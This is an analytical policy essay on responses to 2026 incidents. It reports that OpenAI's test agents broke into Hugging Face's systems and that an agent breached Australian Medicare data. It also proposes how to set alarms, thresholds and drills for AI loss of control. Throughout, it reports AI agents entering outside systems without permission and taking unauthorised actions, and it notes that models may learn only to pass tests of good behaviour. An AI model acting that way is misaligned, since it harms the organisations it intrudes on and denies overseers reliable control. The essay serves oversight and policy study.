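|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 54 at most |
| The victim | 8 at most | 84 |
| The prime minister's office | Not applicable | 92 |
| The public | 8 for the attack, 13 for OpenAI's part in it | 97 at most |

A legal duty to report incidents promptly could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed, which may have been as long as 54 days. Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and detected the intruders before their owner did. At a later hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that nobody knows how many incidents there have been, since many may never become public.

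### July and August

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day.

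The government already had one quick way to stop a model. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Because these were export controls, they would be awkward to use against a model that escaped inside the United States.

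The AI industry also reacted within a week, but mostly to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 24 July many companies signed a letter urging the government not to ban them, and on 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defence. Their argument was reasonable, since Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help. But some safeguards on open models are easy to remove, and nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous one. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic stayed out of the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, but wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed.

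Other companies then found similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a case in early August. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, in which it conceded that it could have responded earlier. By then OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

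### September

The political reaction grew much stronger in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Other researchers at the two companies issued similar warnings that week.

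The effect of these warnings is hard to separate from that of the break-in. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a burst of cooperation between the parties in the week after the researchers spoke out. But Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, justified their request for a vote on AI testing by citing rogue agents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts". The researchers gave politicians a reason to act that week, and the break-in may have made the researchers easier to believe.

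On 10 September Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI. He called its handling of the test "reckless" and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

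On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, as Veiga reports. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed the same day and matched the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Within about a week, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the lawsuit's merits, competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back.

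On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Before the summer, however, its executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule, according to The New York Times.

President Trump's position also shifted, though not towards new laws. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models. Participating companies promise internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

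The Senate held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems caused, but other senators worried about losing to China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

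Congress passed no AI legislation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and the House left for a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), none of the several competing bills had enough support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

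On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. On 30 September, he signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from leaving decisions about discipline and dismissal to AI alone.

### October to December

Several opponents took OpenAI to court. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the case meritless. Florida sought to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. On 16 November California also sued, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

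Australia's government responded more firmly than the US government, although the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. These are still plans, and the government intends to introduce legislation in 2027 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

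In the US midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Sanders, who was himself campaigning on AI, said afterwards that it had been a major issue across the country, but nobody has shown that it decided the result. By early December the kill-switch bill and many others were still pending. Members of both parties were forming a House caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). New federal laws would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

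| Date | Response | Binding? | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House kill-switch bill | No, not passed | None so far |
| 24–27 July | Industry campaign for open models | No | Supported further development |
| 8 September | Coxon's resignation | No | Only indirect, through the debate it helped to start |
| 9 September | California's laws on evaluators and auditors | Yes | No visible effect so far |
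| 10 September | Senate inquiry, with a hearing on 30 September | No new rules | None visible |
| 12 September | Amodei's call to slow down | No | Anthropic and OpenAI promised changes |
| September | Two Senate safety bills | No, blocked | None |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI's pause and withheld model | No, self-imposed | Yes, for a time |
| 29 September | White House accord | No, voluntary | Depends on whether companies keep to it |
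| 3 November | Midterm elections | Not on AI policy | None yet |
| 10 November | Australia's planned regulator | Not yet | None yet |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Only if a court rules for the state | None yet |

Only OpenAI's own decisions clearly interrupted the development of a leading model, and the interruption seems to have been short. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Progress did not visibly slow, though it might have been faster without the incidents.

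OpenAI changed its safety practices more than its pace of development. It increased its monitoring of what agents do and of the reasoning they write out as they work, and took steps to keep models off the internet during testing. These changes are useful, but they are voluntary and OpenAI could reverse them.

### Was the public already worried?

By September the public clearly disliked the pace of AI development, but it is much less clear that the incidents changed people's minds. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important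 for the government to keep AI under human control.

Respondents could call a goal important without giving anything up for it, so the eight in ten may not all be willing to make sacrifices. But respondents did distinguish between goals. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the reason politicians gave most often for not slowing down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) published the results on 8 October. There is no known earlier result from the same pollsters for the "too fast" question, so the answers can't show whether opinion has changed since July.

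Other polls suggest that the worry is older. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stood at 50 percent in 2025. The increase therefore came around the time that chatbots became popular, well before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In a later Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December 2026, more than half did. That suggests opinion had worsened, but some or all of the change may have come before July. In the later poll, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails.

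In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data, a research publication, cited that figure in a comparison of five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The agreement between the surveys makes it unlikely that one pollster's wording produced the result, but it does not show when people became negative.

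If the public was already worried, the incidents may have mattered mainly because they gave politicians and company leaders specific events to respond to. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so candidates could not rely on their party's reputation on the issue. Congress had plenty of public concern to act on, but Washington's main response was an agreement with company leaders whom most Americans distrusted.

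### How good a warning was it?

Taken together, the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents did well on attribution and poorly on emotional impact, two of the eight conditions for an effective warning. These ratings are a judgement.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Probably met | People could still shut the agents down, though nobody knows how much time is left |
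| Visceral | Weak | No deaths, no blackouts and no interruption to daily life |
| Sudden | Partly met | The main attack took days, but companies disclosed related incidents over months |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised OpenAI, but safety researchers had predicted something like it |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI said its own models had done it |
| Backlash | Partly met | Some people called for a pause, others for more AI in cyber defence |
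| Response available | Weak | Many bills existed, but none had enough support |

The incident was unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts and could match them with Hugging Face's evidence. Even so, a sceptic could fairly dismiss it as a badly run experiment, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test and given the agents tasks that might have been impossible. The Medicare breach is slightly harder to dismiss this way because the agent had only been researching medical spending, though it also lacked the safeguards of public models.

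The response condition, one of the eight proposed in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, depends on whether people have already tried the easiest policies and seen them fail, as well as on whether a bill is ready. In September they had not. The accord with the White House was available, quick and acceptable to the companies, so it could take the place of a law for a while. If another serious incident occurs while companies are following the accord, the accord's failure may strengthen the case for binding rules.

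The four ways to fail give a different view, because people at different stages failed in different ways:

- *Not seen.* OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face during the attack, and Australia did not know of the Medicare breach for 84 days.
- *Seen but not believed.* OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious activity in June and let the test go on. Trump dismissed the larger danger as a hoax, and Johnson said that talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated.
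- *Believed but not acted on.* Many members of Congress took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy, and fear of China made restraint harder to support.
- *Acted on too late.* OpenAI acted too late to protect Hugging Face, but it deactivated the research model that had led the attack, and there is no sign that people have lost the ability to restrain AI.

By September, the main obstacle in Congress was getting members to agree on a law. People also argued about asbestos and leaded petrol for decades after somebody had seen the danger. This is a reason not to rely too much on better detection. If OpenAI had caught its agents on 8 July, it could have protected Hugging Face, but Congress would have been no closer to agreeing on a law and might even have had less reason to try.

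### Did the warning work?

There is a good case that the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, led within about ten weeks to a Senate inquiry, promises from two leading companies to slow down, and a paused training programme. A president who had called the danger a hoax signed a safety agreement. *Warning shots*, an essay by a longtime observer of the field, argues that people mostly fail to act on AI because they aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation. On this view, smaller incidents like this one can be enough without a catastrophe, if they draw attention. But the essay also says that concern had been growing very fast since the start of 2026, so the incident doesn't explain the whole response.

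It is also early to complain about the lack of laws. Only four and a half months passed between OpenAI's admission and early December, and Congress was away for part of that time. Even on CFCs, governments took 13 years to agree. Solender points out that big laws with support from both parties now most often follow crises. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the COVID-19 pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The infrastructure law came ten months after the attack, and the other two came about a year and a half after it.

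The case that the warning failed rests on what companies still had to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI mathematically, predicts that a warning shot alone will not change the race if the winner takes nearly everything. It could even speed the race up. Suppose a company believes that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, that its rival's has a 20 percent chance, and that whichever is ready first will be deployed. In a simplified version of the argument,

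*expected harm avoided by going first = (rival's chance of disaster − own chance) × size of the disaster.*

Most AI companies probably believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a warning convinces such a company that the disaster would be twice as bad, going first looks twice as valuable, so the company can take the danger entirely seriously and still hurry. Peters and Ernst reasoned about China in much the same way.

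OpenAI's pause is some evidence against this model, because the company gave up time in a race when no law required it to. But the pause was brief, and the company's main rivals did not announce one. The model also implies that a warning can work if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the damage they cause. California's lawsuit and Australia's planned penalties could therefore matter more than the accord, although neither had cost an AI company anything by early December.

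The more convincing interpretation is that the 2026 incidents drew public and political attention but had not yet led to control over AI. That may change in 2027, when Australia plans to legislate and the new Congress can take up the bills left over from 2026. If both produce only further inquiries and voluntary promises, lack of time will be a much weaker explanation for the lack of control.

Nearly all of the reaction concerned sudden loss of control. Among the laws passed after the incidents, the No Robo Bosses Act comes closest to addressing gradual loss of control, because it keeps a person involved in decisions about other people's jobs. But an employer might be able to comply by having a manager approve whatever the software proposes.

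## How to set alarms in advance and choose when they should sound

Members of Congress proposed a kill switch for AI two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and they were still arguing about it in December. An alarm set in advance could save some of that time, because people would already have agreed which measurement counts as a warning and what happens when it arrives. The procedure has five steps:

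1. Choose indicators, the quantities that show how much control people still have.
2. Decide who measures each one, and give them access to the data.
3. Fix a threshold for each indicator, a value at which an agreed response begins.
4. Attach a response to each threshold and name the person who must carry it out.
5. Rehearse the response and time it.

Rehearsal comes last in the list, but its results help set the thresholds, because an alarm has to sound early enough for the response to finish.

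### What to measure if the loss is gradual

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. In politics, they would track how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. They acknowledge that nobody has an outside reference point for most of these measures, and they don't set thresholds.

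Their list of indicators is long, and some would rise even if AI were serving people well. Three narrower indicators would better measure whether people can still correct or stop what AI does.

One measure that could trigger an alarm is the share of consequential decisions that AI makes without human review, such as refusing a benefit, dismissing a worker or choosing which patient a doctor sees first. It is hard to define what counts as review. A caseworker who approves 300 proposals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, which may be too little time to check them. Auditors could plant some wrong proposals and count how many the caseworkers catch. Counting how often caseworkers overrule the system would tell auditors less, because a low rate may only mean that the system is usually right.

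Another measure is whether a service can run without AI. A tax office could switch off its AI for one day each year and record how much of the normal work its staff complete. This is the most direct test of whether people could still take a task back. It is also easiest to start now, while many offices still employ people who did the work before AI arrived.

The share of public revenue that comes from labour shows how much a government still depends on its people's work:

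*labour's share of revenue = (taxes on wages + social contributions) ÷ total public revenue.*

Tax authorities already hold most of the data, but this indicator would probably move late, since wages may grow in the early years of automation. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in income tax or the discovery of oil. Governments should therefore investigate a fall before doing anything more drastic.

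### What to measure if the loss is sudden

Unauthorised actions by AI agents are an obvious indicator of a sudden loss of control, but a raw count can mislead because it rises when companies run more agents or get better at detecting such actions. A rate, such as serious incidents per million hours of agent work, would adjust for the amount of agent use. Adjusting for better detection is harder, so a company that improved its monitoring could appear to have a worse record than one that had stopped monitoring.

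A useful measure here is time to detection, which runs from the moment an agent does something unauthorised to the moment a responsible person recognises it. OpenAI took 12 days in the Hugging Face case and as many as 54 in the Medicare case. An average of such figures would make detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out every incident that nobody has found yet. Testers could avoid this problem by staging harmless intrusions at known times and measuring how long the monitoring staff take to raise the alarm.

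This indicator deserves particular attention if *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) is right that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but containment is of limited use if they cannot tell when it has failed.

Few of these indicators have a regular, independent source of data today. The questions in the last column are examples, and their numbers are invented.

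| Indicator | Who measures it today | Yes-or-no question for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions without human review | Apparently nobody, across a whole government or economy | Did reviewers catch at least nine in ten planted errors? |
| Ability to run a service without AI | Some organisations that rehearse computer failures, but there are no overall figures | Did the service get through its last day without AI? |
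| Labour's share of public revenue | Tax authorities and finance ministries hold the data | Does at least a third of revenue still come from work? |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | AI companies, which mostly choose what to publish | Did any agent enter an outside system without permission this quarter? |
| Time to detection | Investigators, one incident at a time | Did staff find every staged intrusion within a day? |

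METR asked the US government in 2025 to measure how far AI developers and other critical industries rely on AI. It also wanted officials to prepare requirements, such as outside oversight and tighter security, that would apply above certain thresholds. The measurements would cover part of the table, but somebody else would still need to measure the government's own reliance on AI.

### Why a yes-or-no question helps

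An alarm can be a pass-or-fail test, because Liu and colleagues found that a yes-or-no record of whether the lake froze worried people more than temperatures did. Hardly anyone outside a tax office will care if the share of work it completes on its day without AI falls from 94 percent one year to 91 percent the next. But if the office passes every year until 2029 and fails in 2030, journalists can report the failure and the opposition can question the minister about it.

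The simpler yes-or-no question gives no warning of trouble until the answer changes. An office that passes with 90 percent looks the same as one that passes with 100. Managers may also aim to do just enough to pass. So although the public needs the yes-or-no answer, specialists need to keep watching the underlying percentage.

A yes-or-no answer also has the advantage of revealing little. A company may have good reasons to hide how its newest model works, but it can hardly claim that rivals would learn much from hearing that the model had crossed a threshold.

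### Who can look inside the companies

Outsiders gained much better access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and likened them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI followed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

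METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where the redactions mattered.

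That may be enough for an alarm, as long as people trust the assessor. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks trust is a poor basis for an alarm. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is so young that auditors have few settled claims to check. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot find the mistakes in it and better standards will take longer to develop. METR described much of the redacted evidence as having several plausible interpretations, which supports Cotra's argument. A sensible compromise would be to let assessors announce immediately that a threshold had been crossed and to show the full evidence to a second group bound by secrecy.

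Assessors also depend on what the companies record, and the companies' monitoring of their own agents has gaps. There are also too few assessors. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes METR as saying that it and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI and are struggling to build tests fast enough. METR appears on both companies' lists, so a mistake in its methods could affect both alarms.

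A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that such checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can confirm. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI models, and researchers who study the inside of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

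### How early an alarm must sound

If AI improves while people respond, the alarm has to sound well before the dangerous level. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *R* months. Capability will double *R/d* times before the response is complete, so

*threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−R/d).*

The best-known figure for *d* comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, capability doubles about 3.3 times during a 12-month response, a tenfold increase, so the threshold must be near one tenth of the dangerous level. A 24-month response needs a threshold near one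 hundredth.

The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The last column of this table shows what would happen if the current pace doubled.

| Response time | Threshold if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% of the dangerous level | 32% | 10% |
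| 12 months | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

Thresholds based on the current doubling time should include a margin because progress could speed up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. They expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

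Suppose, as an invented example, that AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Under the formula, a society that needed 12 months to respond would set its alarm at about 100 hours, and one that needed 24 months would set it at about 10. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. At the current pace they would reach 1,000 hours in about 19 months, so the society that needed 24 months would already be five months late.

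Public models are also the wrong ones to watch if companies keep better models to themselves. If a company's private model scores twice as high as the best public model on the measure the alarm uses, an alarm based on public models needs a threshold half as high.

If governments took 13 years to respond, as they did over CFCs, the formula would put the threshold at about one ten-trillionth of the dangerous level. No measurement could work as an alarm at that threshold, and the only remedy would be a faster response. Agreement in advance is valuable because it could make the response faster. If it cut the response from 24 months to 12, the alarm could sound at one tenth of the dangerous level instead of one hundredth, when the evidence would be much stronger.

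### What time horizons leave out

A time horizon doesn't measure danger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can mark the answers. Ordinary jobs are messier and involve other people. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an experienced employee might be much quicker. The horizon also doesn't show whether a model obeys instructions, so a model that breaks into another company's computers could have a shorter horizon than one that is quite safe. The horizon has even less to do with gradual loss of control, which depends on how many decisions people hand over to AI.

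Nobody knows the dangerous level either, and "one tenth" of it may not mean much. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot measure how many times better one is than another. The statistician William Fithian similarly found in METR's data that a rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). The formula can still work if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, since only the timing matters. But the uneven difficulty is a reason to doubt that the pace will stay steady.

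The measurements are also getting harder to make, as METR acknowledges in the full title of its November update. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. An alarm set at 20 hours could not have sounded reliably until somebody wrote harder tasks. Harder tasks are expensive to check because people have to do them too. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

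Some of this uncertainty matters less than it seems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however it treated the human times. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date of an alarm by a little over four months. That is a large shift for a society that needs 12 months' notice, but an alarm set with a decent margin could allow for it.

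The futurist Ramez Naam makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, an alarm based on the tests would sound about 18 months too soon. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the alarm could sound even earlier.

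That would be a serious mistake if the response were drastic. But real work inside a company requires abilities that matter little to a loss of control, such as knowing what a colleague wants. An agent might be a mediocre employee and still be good at breaking into computers. Time horizons are most useful for estimating how long a response can take, and the alarms should depend more on what agents actually do and how quickly people catch them.

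### How often a good alarm would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate alarm will mostly sound for nothing if real danger is rare. Take an invented example in which 5 percent of situations are dangerous. The alarm sounds in 80 percent of the dangerous situations and, by mistake, in 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 situations, 50 are dangerous and set off 40 alarms, while 950 are safe and set off 95. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of real danger is

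*40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.*

The system is useful even though seven in ten of its alarms are false, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to 30 percent and silence lowers it to about 1.2 percent.

A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If one with the same accuracy also sounds, the probability of danger rises to 77 percent. But if both must sound before anyone acts, together they would catch only 64 percent of the dangers. Two tests of the same model by the same organisation may also share mistakes.

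Whether 30 percent is enough depends on the stakes. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there was no need, and *L* the loss that timely action avoids. If *p* is the probability of danger, acting risks an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting risks an average loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when

*p > C ÷ (C + L).*

At 30 percent, action is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 2.4 times the cost of a needless response. Under this rule, one alarm can justify some measures and not others. The costs and losses below are invented and have no particular unit.

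| Measure | *C* | *L* | Act above | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of what agents do | 1 | 99 | 1% | Always, since even a silent alarm leaves a risk of 1.2% |
| Pause a model's release | 10 | 90 | 10% | When one alarm sounds |
| Shut down AI across an industry | 50 | 100 | 33% | When a second, independent alarm sounds too |

People who argue about whether an alarm is reliable enough often have different responses to it in mind. Someone considering an industry-wide shutdown will want more evidence than someone considering a pause, and both can be right.

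The rule is only as good as the estimates of *C* and *L*. For years the US government has required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks, which would at least make people write down their assumptions before an incident. But if someone counts human extinction as an infinite loss, the rule recommends any measure, however small the probability, and no longer helps anyone choose. *C* is also easy to underestimate, because each needless response makes people less likely to believe the next alarm.

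A company that pauses bears most of *C* itself, while a disaster would hurt many people outside the company. If the company counts only its own losses in *L*, it will wait for much stronger evidence than the public would want, which is a strong reason not to let it choose the threshold alone.

### Responses and rehearsals

A usable response names a person, an action and a deadline. For example, a rule could be "If two assessors confirm that an agent has entered an outside system, the head of security stops that model within four hours, and it stays off until the assessors agree that the cause is known." This leaves much less to argue about later than "The regulator will consider appropriate measures." It also sets a condition for ending the pause. Without one, people may resist starting a pause because they fear it will last forever.

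Gradual loss of control needs slower responses. If a tax office failed a test of working for a day without AI, the rule might give it six months to train enough people and pass a second test, and bar it from automating anything further in the meantime. Switching off its AI at once would be foolish, because the office could not yet work without it.

Rehearsals can test whether the alarms and the response to them work. An organiser can announce an invented incident and record when somebody noticed it, when the people in charge believed it, when they agreed what to do and when they had done it. The time from the announcement to the last of these steps is a measured value of *R*, which can replace the guess in the formula. If a ministry assumed it could respond in six months and the rehearsal suggests 12, its threshold should fall from about a third of the dangerous level to about a tenth.

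A drill will probably make the response look faster than it would be in a real emergency. Participants know that nobody will lose money and that no rival country is taking part, and a minister may find it easy to stop an imaginary product. Organisers can make the drill harder by holding it without notice and asking company lawyers to object as they would in a real case.

### How alarms fail

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when the AI industry's most prominent alarm sounded. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protection each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the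 necessary safety procedures". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment. Policies of this kind also helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

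This argument has some merit, because if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the most advanced models will come from companies that care less about safety. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also called for more openness, with sections on published risk reports and outside review. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise under those conditions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some lost all trust in AI companies' safety commitments.

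Anthropic has since paused anyway. By 1 September it had halted some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can stop without having promised to, and perhaps its staff judged these cases better than a rule from 2023 would have. But outsiders could not have known beforehand what would make Anthropic stop, and they have no fixed test for whether it starts again too soon.

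More rules may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research. A commitment to pause only if rivals also paused would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but somebody would have to verify that the rivals had stopped.

People can also move a threshold without admitting it, by changing how they measure models. ErnestScribbler found that counting the people who tried METR's tasks and failed would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A model rated at 80 hours would then be rated at 102 to 118 hours, and would cross a 100-hour threshold without having changed. A change of method could also bring a model back under the threshold. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore fix the method of measurement too, and use both the old and new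 methods for a while after any change.

Gaming the indicators is harder to prevent. AI companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra warns that training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. People can game indicators too. For example, a ministry that must limit automated decisions could call them "recommendations" and have a clerk approve them in bulk. Planted errors and unannounced drills give some protection, because nobody can prepare for a test without knowing which case is the test.

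An alarm may also sound in time but achieve nothing because people don't act on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert 11 days before the main attack on Hugging Face, but they let the test continue. If they had followed a rule to stop first and investigate afterwards, they would have lost a few days of testing if the alert had been false.

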